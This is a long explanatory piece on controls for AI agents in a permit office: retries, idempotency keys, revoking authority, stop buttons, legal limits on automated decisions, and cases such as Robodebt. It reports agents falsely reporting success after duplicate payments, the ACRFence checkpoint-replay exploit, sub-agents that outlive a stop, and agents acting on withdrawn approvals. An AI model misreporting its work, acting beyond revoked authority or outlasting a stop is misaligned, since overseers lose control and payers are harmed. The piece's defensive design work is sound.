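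If an agent's credentials can delete both the records and their backups, one mistake can remove both. A copy with a different provider also protects against the first provider's errors. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that a fund managing $124 billion would have lost everything it stored with Google Cloud if it hadn't kept a backup elsewhere.

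The office should also decide who undoes an action. Abdelwahab observes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going and may make things worse trying to fix it. He gives no figures, but the agent at PocketOS was trying to repair something. The permit office could let its agent cancel its own drafts and held payments, but have a clerk restore old records.

### The cost of waiting

A holding period prevents only the errors that someone notices in time. In the permit office, 300 errors take effect each year and cost a total of €6,000 after recovery. Suppose the emails to payers reveal 40% of those errors before the money leaves. The office then keeps the full amount in 120 cases where it would otherwise have recovered three quarters, so r rises from 0.75 to 0.85 and the yearly loss falls by €2,400.

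In return, everyone waits two days longer. If all 10,000 cases ended in a refund, the delay would cost applicants about €220 a year in interest at 5%. That is a small sum, but the delay may matter much more to someone who needs the €80 for rent. Some payers will also reply to the emails with questions. If one in 100 does, and each answer takes a clerk 15 minutes at €40 an hour, the office spends €1,000 and keeps €1,400 of its saving.

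Some actions shouldn't wait. An office that discovers a stolen token has to cancel it immediately, even if it might be cancelling the wrong one. If an applicant asks the office to erase her personal data, a 30-day bin keeps it 30 days longer than she wanted. Delaying a refusal letter also gives little protection, because the applicant may not learn of the mistake until the letter arrives, and by then she needs someone to reopen the decision.

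### When people count on the undo

Knowing that an action can be undone can make people less careful before they take it. A clerk who can cancel a payment until Wednesday may read Monday's approval request more quickly. With the holding period in place, the permit office's saving of €2,400 would disappear if the share of errors that get past the checks rose from 50% to 83%. The number of disclosures would also rise, and a holding period on payments would not reduce it.

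This risk is plausible, but the evidence for it here is one founder's account. Leib reports that Crane told ABC News, "I thought we were protected". Crane had backups, but he hadn't realised that Railway kept them on the same volume as the data. His account doesn't show how common this is, and his trust in the backups may not have changed how he used the agent.

Regular tests give staff a more realistic idea of what they can undo. Railway recommends practising a restore on a schedule and recording how long it took and how old the backup was. If the permit office finds in a test that it needs six hours to restore the previous night's backup, a clerk who approves a bulk change at 4 p.m. knows that undoing it could take until 10 p.m. and that her colleagues might have to re-enter that day's work.

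## Retrying, revoking and stopping in the middle of a case

Suppose the permit agent requests the €80 refund on claim 4,117 and the bank pays it, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the office. The office's program records only a timeout, as it would if the request had never reached the bank or if the bank were still working on it.

### Three wrong responses

The program might pay again, leaving the payer with €160. The rule against a second refund on the same claim doesn't help, because the office has no record of the first. A program that retried every minute could pay out €4,800 in an hour on this one claim without reaching the daily cap of €5,000.

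It might instead record a failure and release the €80 it had reserved. The office's books would then be wrong, and a clerk who saw the entry a week later could pay the claim again in good faith.

Or it might abandon the case. If the request never reached the bank, the payer never gets her money. If the bank did pay, she has €80 and no decision letter, and the permit record doesn't show the refund.

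Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, consider a similar refund in which the person on whose authority the program acted loses the right to make payments before the program resumes. The office must then decide separately whether to check if the bank paid and whether to send another payment request. Checking requires only permission to look, and the office should do it even if nobody may pay any more. Sending another request requires authority at the moment of sending.

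### Why checking first can fail

A careful agent would search the bank's list of payments and retry only if the refund was missing. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this approach using simulated services and a hidden ledger of what had happened. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still in progress, they produced a duplicate in 56%. Many had checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests went through.

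Waiting before the check helps only if the office knows how long a request can stay in progress. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate. Li caused the faults deliberately, so these rates don't show how often such faults would occur at a real bank.

### One key for one refund

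An idempotency key is a unique value that lets the receiving system recognise repeats of the same request and count them as one. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, set out how a system should respond to a repeated key. For a payment, the bank should return the earlier result if it has finished the first request, return an error if it is still processing that request, and refuse if the key arrives with a different amount or payee. Their draft standard expired in April 2026, but payment companies such as Stripe and Adyen already use such keys.

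When Li offered keys on every action that needed one, duplicates of requests still in progress fell from 61% to 9% across four models. Where the network delivered a request twice, duplicates fell from 74% to 7%. None of the 432 retries of in-progress requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

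The office's program should therefore manage the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent, the type of action, its content and a block of time. But a retry would get a new key if it fell in the next block of time or if the model worded the reason differently. It is safer to generate a random key once, save it with the claim before the first attempt, and reuse it for every retry. The office also needs to know when the bank deletes old keys, because the bank treats a retry after that as a new payment.

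### The recovery procedure

The key is part of a durable record of external effects, which the program keeps in a database so that it survives a crash. Comparing that record with the bank's own is called reconciliation. The whole procedure could look like this:

```
before paying:
    check that the refund is authorised
    save the claim, payee, amount and a new key
    reserve €80, then send the request with the key

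if a confirmation arrives:
    save it at once and mark the refund "paid"

if none arrives:
    mark the refund "unknown" and keep the €80 reserved
    ask the bank about the key

    bank has paid:
        save its answer and mark the refund "paid"
    bank has refused for good:
        mark the refund "not paid" and release the €80
        (any new attempt starts again from the top)
    no clear answer:
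        if the refund is still authorised and the key still valid:
            send the same request with the same key
        otherwise:
            leave it "unknown" and give it to a clerk
```

An empty search result counts as "no clear answer", because the bank may still be working on the request. Resending the request to find out what happened will trigger the payment if the first one never arrived, so the program checks authority again before resending. It should also limit the number of retries and give the case to a clerk when it reaches the limit.

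### 336 interrupted refunds

Marla and Bhatnagar of Arya.ai wrote similar rules into a specification. It allows a program to repeat a payment request only if the program still has authority to pay and either the bank will recognise the key from the first request or that request can no longer take effect. The money for a refund stays reserved while the refund's outcome is unknown.

They then ran a scripted refund through 14 sequences of events, such as a lost confirmation or a withdrawn approval. They used three kinds of simulated provider: one that recognises keys, one that only answers queries about past payments, and one that does neither. They tested each combination with four recovery policies on two platforms for resuming interrupted work, for a total of 336 runs. A checker compared each run with a ledger that the recovering program couldn't access. Both platforms gave the same results,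 so the table shows the 42 runs per policy on one of them.

| Recovery policy | Runs that met the specification | Refunds correctly completed | Correctly refused | Left as unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with a new key, relying on the old approval | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Check authority, then send again with a new key | 36 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Send again with the old key | 31 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
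| Look up the first payment and never send again | 42 | 21 | 15 | 6 |

Checking authority prevented new payments after that authority had been withdrawn, but six runs still paid twice, because someone authorised to pay a refund can pay it twice. Reusing the key failed in nine runs where the provider didn't recognise keys or had deleted this one. In six runs, some of them among those nine, reusing the key meant sending a request that nobody had the authority to send.

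The last policy scored perfectly because the specification accepts "unknown" as a valid outcome, and a program that never sends a second request can't cause a duplicate by retrying. Somebody would still have to settle those six refunds. The same team wrote the policies, the simulated provider and the checker, and the tests involved no language model, real bank or agents working at the same time. The more useful finding is that programs that had saved the confirmation before the interruption could finish the refund even with the least helpful provider.

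### Agents that forget what they did

Many agent frameworks save copies of the agent's state, called checkpoints, and can restore them after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse any payments the agent made after that checkpoint was saved.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone could exploit this. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. After the transfer succeeds, a receipt service that Bob controls returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent pays again. The model generates a new reference number, so the bank treats this as a new payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total. In an experiment with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all 10 runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the 10 that did not.

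Someone can also reuse an approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data. After the agent has deleted it, a dishonest employee restores the agent to its state just after the approval and directs it to a different customer. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only the approval's signature, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals. The trials were few and used one model, but the weakness is still clear because a signature can't show whether someone has already used an approval.

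Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same as an earlier one, the agent would get the recorded answer without the action running again. If it differed, the system would block it until the run explicitly started a new branch. They haven't built or tested this, and the second model could misjudge a request or be manipulated. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) has since tested how five frameworks resume work and offers a broadly similar fix.

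A key alone may not be enough if the agent replans the case. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that the agent may then split a request or switch tools. For example, the permit agent might replace one €80 payment with two of €40. The payment system can handle this without a second model by reserving the €80 against claim 4,117 and refusing any further payment on that claim.

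### How long a revocation takes

Suppose that at 9:20 the head of the refunds unit withdraws the agent's right to pay. Whether this stops a particular refund depends on how far that refund has progressed.

| Work under way at 9:20 | What may still happen | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A payment that the bank is processing | The bank completes it | A cancellation by the bank, if it isn't too late |
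| A token, or a saved result of an earlier permission check | Other systems keep accepting it | A check of current authority with each payment |
| A payment queued for the evening | The evening run sends it | A new check when it leaves the queue |
| A sub-agent's task | The sub-agent continues with its own token | Withdrawal of every token issued under the first one |

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that sub-agents can keep running unseen after someone terminates the agent that started them, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them. But a sub-agent may also be working for another clerk, whose claims should go ahead. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, would let that work continue only if it can rely entirely on the other clerk's authority.

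The slowest route determines how long the revocation takes. If tokens last ten minutes, the payment system updates its copy of the permissions every five, and queued payments go to the bank at 17:00 without a new check, the last payment could leave seven hours and 40 minutes after the revocation. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends declaring a time limit in advance, recording the actual delay and what the agent completed in the meantime, and treating any overrun as an incident for people to handle.

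Telling the agent that it has lost its authority helps, but not reliably. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact behind it, could change after the agent had read it. Without notice of the change, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have checked for it. A timely notice prevented nearly all the unauthorised actions by three of the models but fewer by the other two. The payment system should therefore check authority as part of the payment itself, because someone could withdraw the approval between an earlier check and the payment.

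### What a stop button leaves behind

A stop button may end the agent's session without ending its work. Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks in *Stop Means Stop* and found that an action could still take effect after the software had reported a cancellation.

Stopping everything at once can also do damage. Suppose at 10:00 the agent changes the permit record to "refunded €80", queues the payment for the evening and posts the decision letter. At 10:02 a clerk presses stop, which ends the session and clears the queue. The record now shows a refund that nobody has paid, and the payer will get a letter promising her the money. If she calls, a clerk who checks the record will tell her the office has paid.

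The office also needs an accurate report of what the button did. Zhu and Wang's design reports that the withdrawn authority can cause no further actions, that it still can, or that the system can't tell. The design never treats a timeout as proof that the work has stopped.

### Where each step can stop

A safe stopping state is one in which the office's records match what has happened outside, nothing can take effect later without someone knowing, and a clerk can take over the case. The refund agent's steps could have these:

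| Step | Safe stopping state | If the stop comes in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Read the application | The claim is open and unchanged | Return it to the queue |
| Identify the payer | The payer's name is marked "unconfirmed" | Discard any partial match |
| Apply the fee rule | The decision is a draft | Mark the draft as incomplete |
| Amend the permit record | The refund entry reads "pending", or as it did before | Undo the agent's entry if nobody has changed it since |
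| Pay | The payment is confirmed, or certain not to happen | Mark it "unknown", keep the €80 reserved and ask the bank |
| Send the decision | The letter is still in the outbox, or recorded as sent | Find out whether it went, and correct it if it was wrong |

The order of the steps also matters. The record stays accurate wherever the agent is stopped if it writes "pending" before it pays, changes this to "paid" only after the bank confirms, and sends the letter last, since the office can't recall it.

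Once the money has been sent, stopping may be worse than finishing, because the payer still needs her decision. The office's program should save the bank's confirmation and give the letter to a clerk. It shouldn't leave this to the agent, which may have been stopped because an attacker had taken control of it.

Han and Boyle (2026) argue in *From Emergence to Reversibility* that stopping an agent needs less evidence than restarting it. A clerk could be allowed to stop the agent on suspicion alone. Before a restart, someone would have to settle the "unknown" refunds and confirm who now has authority, and approvals from before the stop would no longer count.

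Han and Boyle also warn that a restriction can keep operating after it has lost its effect. If the office later lets the agent credit refunds to applicants' city accounts, a button that blocks only bank transfers would still work as designed, but the agent could keep paying refunds. After each such change, the office could test the button in a copy of the system by pressing it during each of the six steps and comparing the records with what the simulated bank and post room received.

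## Which decisions an institution may hand over, and how it corrects them

A permit office can build every control described so far and still let its agent make decisions that the agent has no legal power to make. Suppose the city's fee by-law gives the head of the building department the power to decide on refunds, and an IT administrator gives the agent's account permission to pay refunds of up to €500. She can grant that permission because she runs the system, but she can't give the agent the power to decide on refunds because she never had it.

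Public officials get their powers from legislation and can usually delegate them only as far as the legislation allows. British courts give ministers more freedom by letting civil servants take most decisions in a minister's name, because no minister could take them all and the minister still answers to Parliament for them. Courts developed that reasoning for human officials, so it gives an institution little assurance that it may delegate decisions to software.

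Until parliament changed the law in autumn 2026, section 18(3) of Austria's General Administrative Procedure Act explicitly required a human to approve every decision. According to official notes from Parlament Österreich, this approval is an act of will by the authority in the individual case, and fully automated systems are therefore incompatible with it. An Austrian office would have needed a new law to let an agent make decisions without human approval, even if the agent's technical permissions were flawless.

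### Preparing a case, applying a rule, using discretion

Whether an office may automate a step often depends on the kind of work involved. Preparing a case means collecting facts and papers for someone else's decision. An office applies a fixed rule when the law allows only one correct result once the facts are known. It has discretion when the law lets it choose between several lawful results, such as when a by-law says it "may" waive a fee in cases of hardship. German law also recognises a margin of judgement, where the law uses an open term and courts largely accept the authority's view of whether it applies. A standard example is marking a state examination.

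| Step | Kind of work | When an official may have to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Read the application | Preparation | The remarks raise something the form doesn't cover |
| Identify the payer | Preparation | Two people could be the payer and the evidence conflicts |
| Apply the fee rule | A fixed rule, if the by-law says the office "must" refund | The by-law says "may", or the applicant asks for a hardship waiver |
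| Amend the permit record | Carrying out the decision | Someone has changed the entry in the meantime |
| Pay | Carrying out the decision | The payment differs from the decision |
| Send the decision | Giving the decision legal effect | Nobody with authority has made or adopted the decision |

Under German law, a decision takes effect when the authority notifies the person concerned. The agent therefore turns a draft into a binding decision by sending the letter, although this looks like the most clerical of the six steps.

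The third step also takes more judgment than it appears to. The by-law gives the office no discretion over the applicant who wrote that she wouldn't be building this year, but someone still has to decide whether she withdrew her project or only postponed it. An older program would have required her to tick a box. Offices want language models because the models can read such letters, but an agent that reads one has to weigh evidence even though the rule is fixed.

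### Germany's section 35a

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act (a binding decision in an individual case) fully automatically under two conditions. A legal rule must permit it, and the case must involve neither discretion nor a margin of judgement, according to Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. An €80 refund that follows strictly from the by-law could meet the second condition, but the office would still need a rule permitting automation.

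German law lets institutions automate some kinds of decisions. Under *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, reproduced by Gesetze Bayern, regional broadcasters may automate notices for the household broadcasting fee where they have no discretion or margin of judgement. Guckelberger (2024) explains in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that authorities may automate decisions in tax and social law unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case.

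Most German states have copied section 35a into their own acts. A text from the state parliament of Baden-Württemberg pairs it with a duty to consider facts that a person has supplied and that the automated process would miss. Under that duty, a clerk has to read the remarks box if the office withholds it from its agent to guard against prompt injection. An applicant may have written there, for example, that she paid the fee twice.

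The federal interior ministry wants to loosen section 35a. Under its draft, reported in Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten*, each authority could decide whether to automate, without a special legal rule for each use. Officials would still decide cases that heavily affect fundamental rights or need complex weighing, and cases where the applicant gives understandable reasons for a closer look. The ministry expects savings of €226 million a year at first. The draft requires adequate controls, such as a risk management system, but doesn't specify what these should look like. The cabinet didn't adopt the draft with other measures on 2 December 2026, and *Bürokratieabbau* reported that it was due the following week.

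The same draft would treat a company's permit as granted if the authority hadn't decided within three months of receiving complete documents. If a permit agent put an application in the wrong queue, the company could then get a permit that nobody had assessed. A check on the agent's proposed actions wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would have proposed nothing.

### Austria's new section 18a

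Austria's lower house voted on 23 September to let authorities issue written decisions fully automatically, using either fixed rules or AI, and the upper house approved the law on 8 October. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* that the new section 18a describes fairly precisely what such a system must be able to do. According to APA-OTS's *QR-Code statt Zettelwirtschaft* (2026), a government press release, the authority must be able to intervene at any time, must keep checking that the decisions are lawful, and must label them as automated. Each system must also be technically traceable and have a documented test phase.

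The government must also name the permitted areas in advance by ordinance. It gives fee notices as a suitable example and says individual building decisions are excluded. If an ordinance covered fee refunds, an Austrian permit office might therefore be able to automate them, but not its permits.

How much this protects people depends on the ordinances. Heute's *KI statt Beamte* (2026), relaying a report by the technology site heise, notes that the law also covers cases involving discretion, which section 35a excludes. APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026) reports that the responsible state secretary, Alexander Pröll, told a parliamentary committee that only similar mass cases would qualify, and that a ministry official said AI would not evaluate evidence. If the ordinances follow those assurances, an agent could settle a claim on which the applicant had ticked "withdrawn", but a clerk would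 have to interpret the letter about not building this year. A later government could write broader ordinances under the same law.

### When a human's signature counts

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Refusing even an €80 refund that the by-law grants probably has legal effects, because it denies a legal entitlement. A city could rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law if the rule permitting automation also contained suitable safeguards.

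European data protection authorities have long said that an office can't avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve each refusal as a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for how likely a person was to repay, and a bank that received a poor score refused the person a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on that score. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without protection, since the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker.

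The case involved two companies, so it doesn't settle what happens when a clerk and an agent work in the same office. But an applicant could make a similar argument if the clerk approved nearly every refusal in a few seconds. The office would need evidence that she sometimes reaches a different result, and a record of approvals alone wouldn't provide it.

The UK has moved away from the EU rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifts the general restriction but keeps a stricter one for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations that make other significant decisions automatically must tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. A British permit office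 could therefore automate refusals more easily than a German one, but it would need staff to handle complaints.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to involve people in decisions with more serious effects. Before using a system, a department completes a questionnaire that places it on one of four levels. These range from Level I, where the effects are minor, brief and reversible, to Level IV, where they are very serious, irreversible and perpetual. Departments may fully automate decisions at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, people must take part at defined points and a human must make the final decision.

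This resembles Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, which sorts an agent's actions by whether someone can undo them, but the Directive assesses the effect on the person rather than the state of a database. An office can correct a wrong refusal in its records within seconds, but if the applicant has already missed a rent payment because of it, the effect on her is much harder to reverse.

The Directive avoids one difficulty with section 35a, because a department doesn't have to prove that a rule leaves no room for judgement. But a decision with small effects may still require a judgement that a model makes badly. If the permit office rated hardship waivers at Level I because each is worth only €80, the Directive's rule on human involvement alone would not require a clerk to decide them.

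### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Article also says overseers should stay aware of automation bias, though awareness doesn't guarantee that they catch errors. Under Article 26, the institution using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and, if the system makes or assists decisions about people in the areas the Act lists, tell them that it is in use.

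These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and access to public benefits. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The permit agent probably wouldn't be high-risk even then. The list includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential public assistance, and a refunded permit fee hardly counts as such assistance. Similar software in a benefits office could fall into this category. The Act exempts some systems in listed areas if they only prepare a human's assessment and pose no significant risk, but never if they profile people. An agent that collects receipts for a benefits officer might qualify, but it would lose its basis for the exemption if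 the office later let it decide claims.

### A letter that nobody decided to send

In December 2014, the Australian Taxation Office wrote to a taxpayer named Pintarich, inviting him to settle his debt with a lump sum of about A$839,000, which the letter described as including an estimated interest charge. An official had entered details into a system that produced letters from a template, and hadn't checked the result. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest, arguing that it had never decided to waive the rest.

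In 2018, two of the three judges in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* held that to make a decision, an official must reach a conclusion in their mind and express it outwardly. The tax office's letter met only the second requirement, so it was not a decision. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with automated systems. He also saw a danger in letting an authority disown what looked to the recipient like a decision.

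An agent's refund letter might fail the majority's test too, because no official reaches a conclusion about the case. If it did, the applicant couldn't rely on the letter, and it might be unclear whether she had a decision to appeal. Legislation can prevent this. Australian social security law lets the department's head arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats their decisions as the head's own. *Pintarich* shows why such a provision matters, although the case concerned a template and a particular tax law rather than an AI agent.

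In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for what its chatbot had told a passenger. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page on the website, the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal member said the airline was, in effect, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called a "remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

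The chatbot had no power to pay or change anything, so an office that limits a model to answering questions can still owe money for what the model writes. The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't examine whether a language model had produced the text. The contrast with *Pintarich* is also largely due to the law that applied, since Moffatt sued a company for careless advice, while Pintarich needed to show that an official had used a statutory power. If a permit office's chatbot wrongly promised a refund that the city has no legal power to pay, whether the applicant got compensation would depend on the country.

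### Appeals as a form of undo

Safin and Balta note that undoing a completed filing requires a formal cancellation or an appeal. These procedures correct decisions, much as restoration and compensation correct records and payments. If an authority annuls a wrong refusal with effect from the day it was made, it restores the applicant's legal position. Paying her the €80 late is compensation, because she has gone without it in the meantime. An authority can also reopen a case without waiting for a complaint, which is the only remedy for people who never learn that a decision was wrong.

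Austria's new law makes it easy to object to an automated decision. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that section 18a gives people two weeks to object, and that a human decides anew if they do. According to Heute, they don't have to give reasons, and the objection cancels the automated decision retroactively.

The effort matters a great deal when the sum is small. A rational applicant appeals if

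**chance of winning × amount at stake > cost of appealing**

Suppose an AI agent refuses an applicant's €80 claim, and she thinks she has a 40% chance of getting the money back if she appeals. An appeal is then worth €32 to her. If it takes two hours and she values her time at €20 an hour, it costs her €40, so she won't appeal. If she can send a one-line objection in ten minutes, she will. Now suppose the agent wrongly refuses 100 such claims a year. If 20 applicants go through a full appeal and win, the other 80 lose €6,400 between them, which appears in the office's accounts as money saved. If 60 send the short objection and win, the loss falls to €3,200.

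People whose claims the agent rightly refused can also object. If 500 of them did, and each objection took a clerk 15 minutes at €40 an hour, the office would spend €5,000 to return an additional €3,200 to applicants. This may still be justified, because the expense falls on the office and the €3,200 belongs to people who did nothing wrong. The office could reduce both sums by having a clerk check refusals before they go out.

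The rules on payment during an appeal also determine who bears the cost of an error. In Germany, an objection to an administrative decision normally suspends it, but not if the decision concerns public charges and costs. A resident who receives a wrong fee notice therefore usually has to pay first and wait for a refund. If she can't easily afford to wait, a successful appeal after six months returns her money but doesn't undo the harm of having gone without it.

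Corrections can also hurt people. Elisabeth Kittl, a Green member of Austria's upper house, warned of legal uncertainty because authorities can revoke automated decisions on their own initiative within two months, according to APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). This power would let the permit office quickly correct a batch of wrong refusals, but the office could also use it to reclaim €80 from someone who had received and spent the money in good faith. German law protects people who have relied on a payment decision, unless they knew it was wrong or gave false information. An office could adopt a similar rule for its agent's errors and absorb small overpayments.

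### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, people had to correct a system's errors one by one. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used rule-based automation, not an AI agent. The welfare agency compared the income benefit recipients reported every two weeks with annual figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't supply other evidence, the system divided the annual income evenly over the year.

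Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose her job and correctly report no income while on benefits. Averaging her annual income over the year's 26 fortnights assigns her A$1,000 for each. She then appears to have concealed A$13,000 during her 13 fortnights on benefits, and the agency demands some of the benefits back. To defend herself, she has to find her payslips, sometimes from years before.

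The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from families of people who had taken their own lives. It found that the scheme had cost the government A$971 million and saved A$406 million. The government repaid the money, cancelled the debts and paid A$112 million in compensation under a 2021 settlement. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

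Most of the controls in the earlier sections would have done little to stop this. The software had permission to raise debts, and checking its calculations would have shown only that each debt followed from the rule. The problem was the rule itself, and government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way had no legal basis. A permit office could make the same mistake by telling an agent to treat every unanswered letter as a withdrawn claim, which the agent would then do in thousands of cases.

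Appeals didn't stop it either. From 2017 onwards, members of the administrative appeals tribunal set aside debts based on averaging. The department didn't appeal those rulings or apply them to everyone else, and first-level rulings weren't published, so other recipients couldn't cite them. Each successful appeal corrected one debt while the system produced more. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

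A permit office can guard against this by treating a successful appeal as a possible fault in the process. When a clerk grants an objection, she could record whether the agent misread that one letter or applied a wrong rule. If it applied a wrong rule, the office would stop the agent from using that rule, search for every claim decided the same way, and repay those applicants without asking them to appeal. The records needed for this search are easier to keep from the start than to reconstruct. This is presumably why Digital NSW recommends that agencies make sure they can export an agent's inputs, actions and outputs before they begin a pilot.

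### Who answers for the architect's €80

Suppose the agent again pays the architect instead of the client. The client can still claim the refund from the city, which owes it to her. She shouldn't have to find out whether the clerk, the model or a supplier caused the mistake. Similarly, German law normally makes the state liable to a person injured by an official's error, and lets the state recover the money from the official only in cases of intent or gross negligence. A claim for damages normally requires an official's breach of duty, which is harder to identify if no official handled the case. The client doesn't need to show such a breach to claim the refund itself.

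Within the institution, people can answer for what they controlled.

| Who | What they control | What they could answer for |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk who approved the payment | Reading one request | Ignoring a different name on the receipt she saw |
| The manager who runs the agent | Its tasks, limits and reviewers | Letting it pay accounts that nobody had checked |
| The city | The by-law, the budget and the purchase | Repaying the client and funding proper checks |
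| The vendor | The software it supplied | A defect, such as a screen that showed the wrong payee |

Digital NSW advises agencies to give each agent one accountable owner, usually from the business side, who decides what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and what stays with humans. It recommends a default limit of three to five agents per owner, because naming an owner achieves little if that person has no time to supervise.

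The vendor's share depends largely on the contract, and suppliers often cap their liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, and member states must apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed data, but not for purely financial losses, so the client couldn't use it to recover a misdirected €80. A city that wants the vendor to share such losses has to negotiate this before signing the contract.

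According to Heute, Süleyman Zorba of the Greens objected that the Austrian law leaves responsibility for errors unresolved. The newspaper also reports that automated decisions will no longer carry the name of a responsible person. Applicants can still turn to the authority, which issues the decision and has to deal with objections. But the missing name can make it harder to find out who inside the authority should have noticed a faulty rule.

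### Blame without control

Putting a clerk's name on every decision also risks blaming the clerk for the system's failures. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a reviewer can absorb blame and protect the system and the organisation behind it.

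A clerk who reviews every refund and catches half of the errors still approves 300 wrong refunds a year, by the permit office's figures. She has done the job the office planned, so disciplining her for one of the 300 would punish her for an error rate that her managers had accepted.

It is fair to blame the clerk if the receipt plainly showed another name, because she had the evidence on her screen and the authority to stop the payment. Reviewers also have little reason to read carefully if nobody answers for an approval. Blaming her is much less fair if she had 20 seconds, saw only a summary, or had been told to keep her refusals down. Article 26 of the AI Act rightly requires overseers to have competence, authority and support, and an institution that hasn't provided these has a poor case for blaming the overseer.

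Another reply is to hold the manager responsible instead. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer's *Germany* (2026) describes civil servants who leave routine cases to automation as becoming similar to process managers. Someone in that role can set the limits and the length of each review. But the manager can't see inside the model either, and may have inherited the agent from a predecessor or had it imposed by the city. Elish's argument could then apply to the manager too.

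Some people therefore argue for dropping individual responsibility and making the institution pay for every error. This protects applicants and clerks, and gives the city a financial reason to improve the agent. Robodebt suggests that it isn't enough, because taxpayers funded the compensation, not the officials and ministers who had kept the scheme going. The Royal Commission, which put referrals of individuals for further investigation in a sealed chapter, looked at who had known about the legal problem and who could have stopped the scheme. Those are better grounds for blame than being the last person to handle a case.

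## Raising and lowering an agent's autonomy on its record

A manager responsible for an agent's limits needs grounds for changing them. Suppose that for three months, clerks in the permit office have reviewed every refund the agent proposed and found few mistakes, and the head of the refunds unit wants to stop reviewing some of them. She has to know exactly what the agent may do without review, whether its record justifies that, and how she would reverse the change.

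### Five roles for the clerk

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by what the user does while the agent works.

| Level | User's role | How a refund claim would proceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk runs the case and asks the agent for help, such as a summary of the receipts |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the steps, and she can take over the agent's part at any time |
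| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for her advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to her only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent settles the case, and she can only watch or switch it off |

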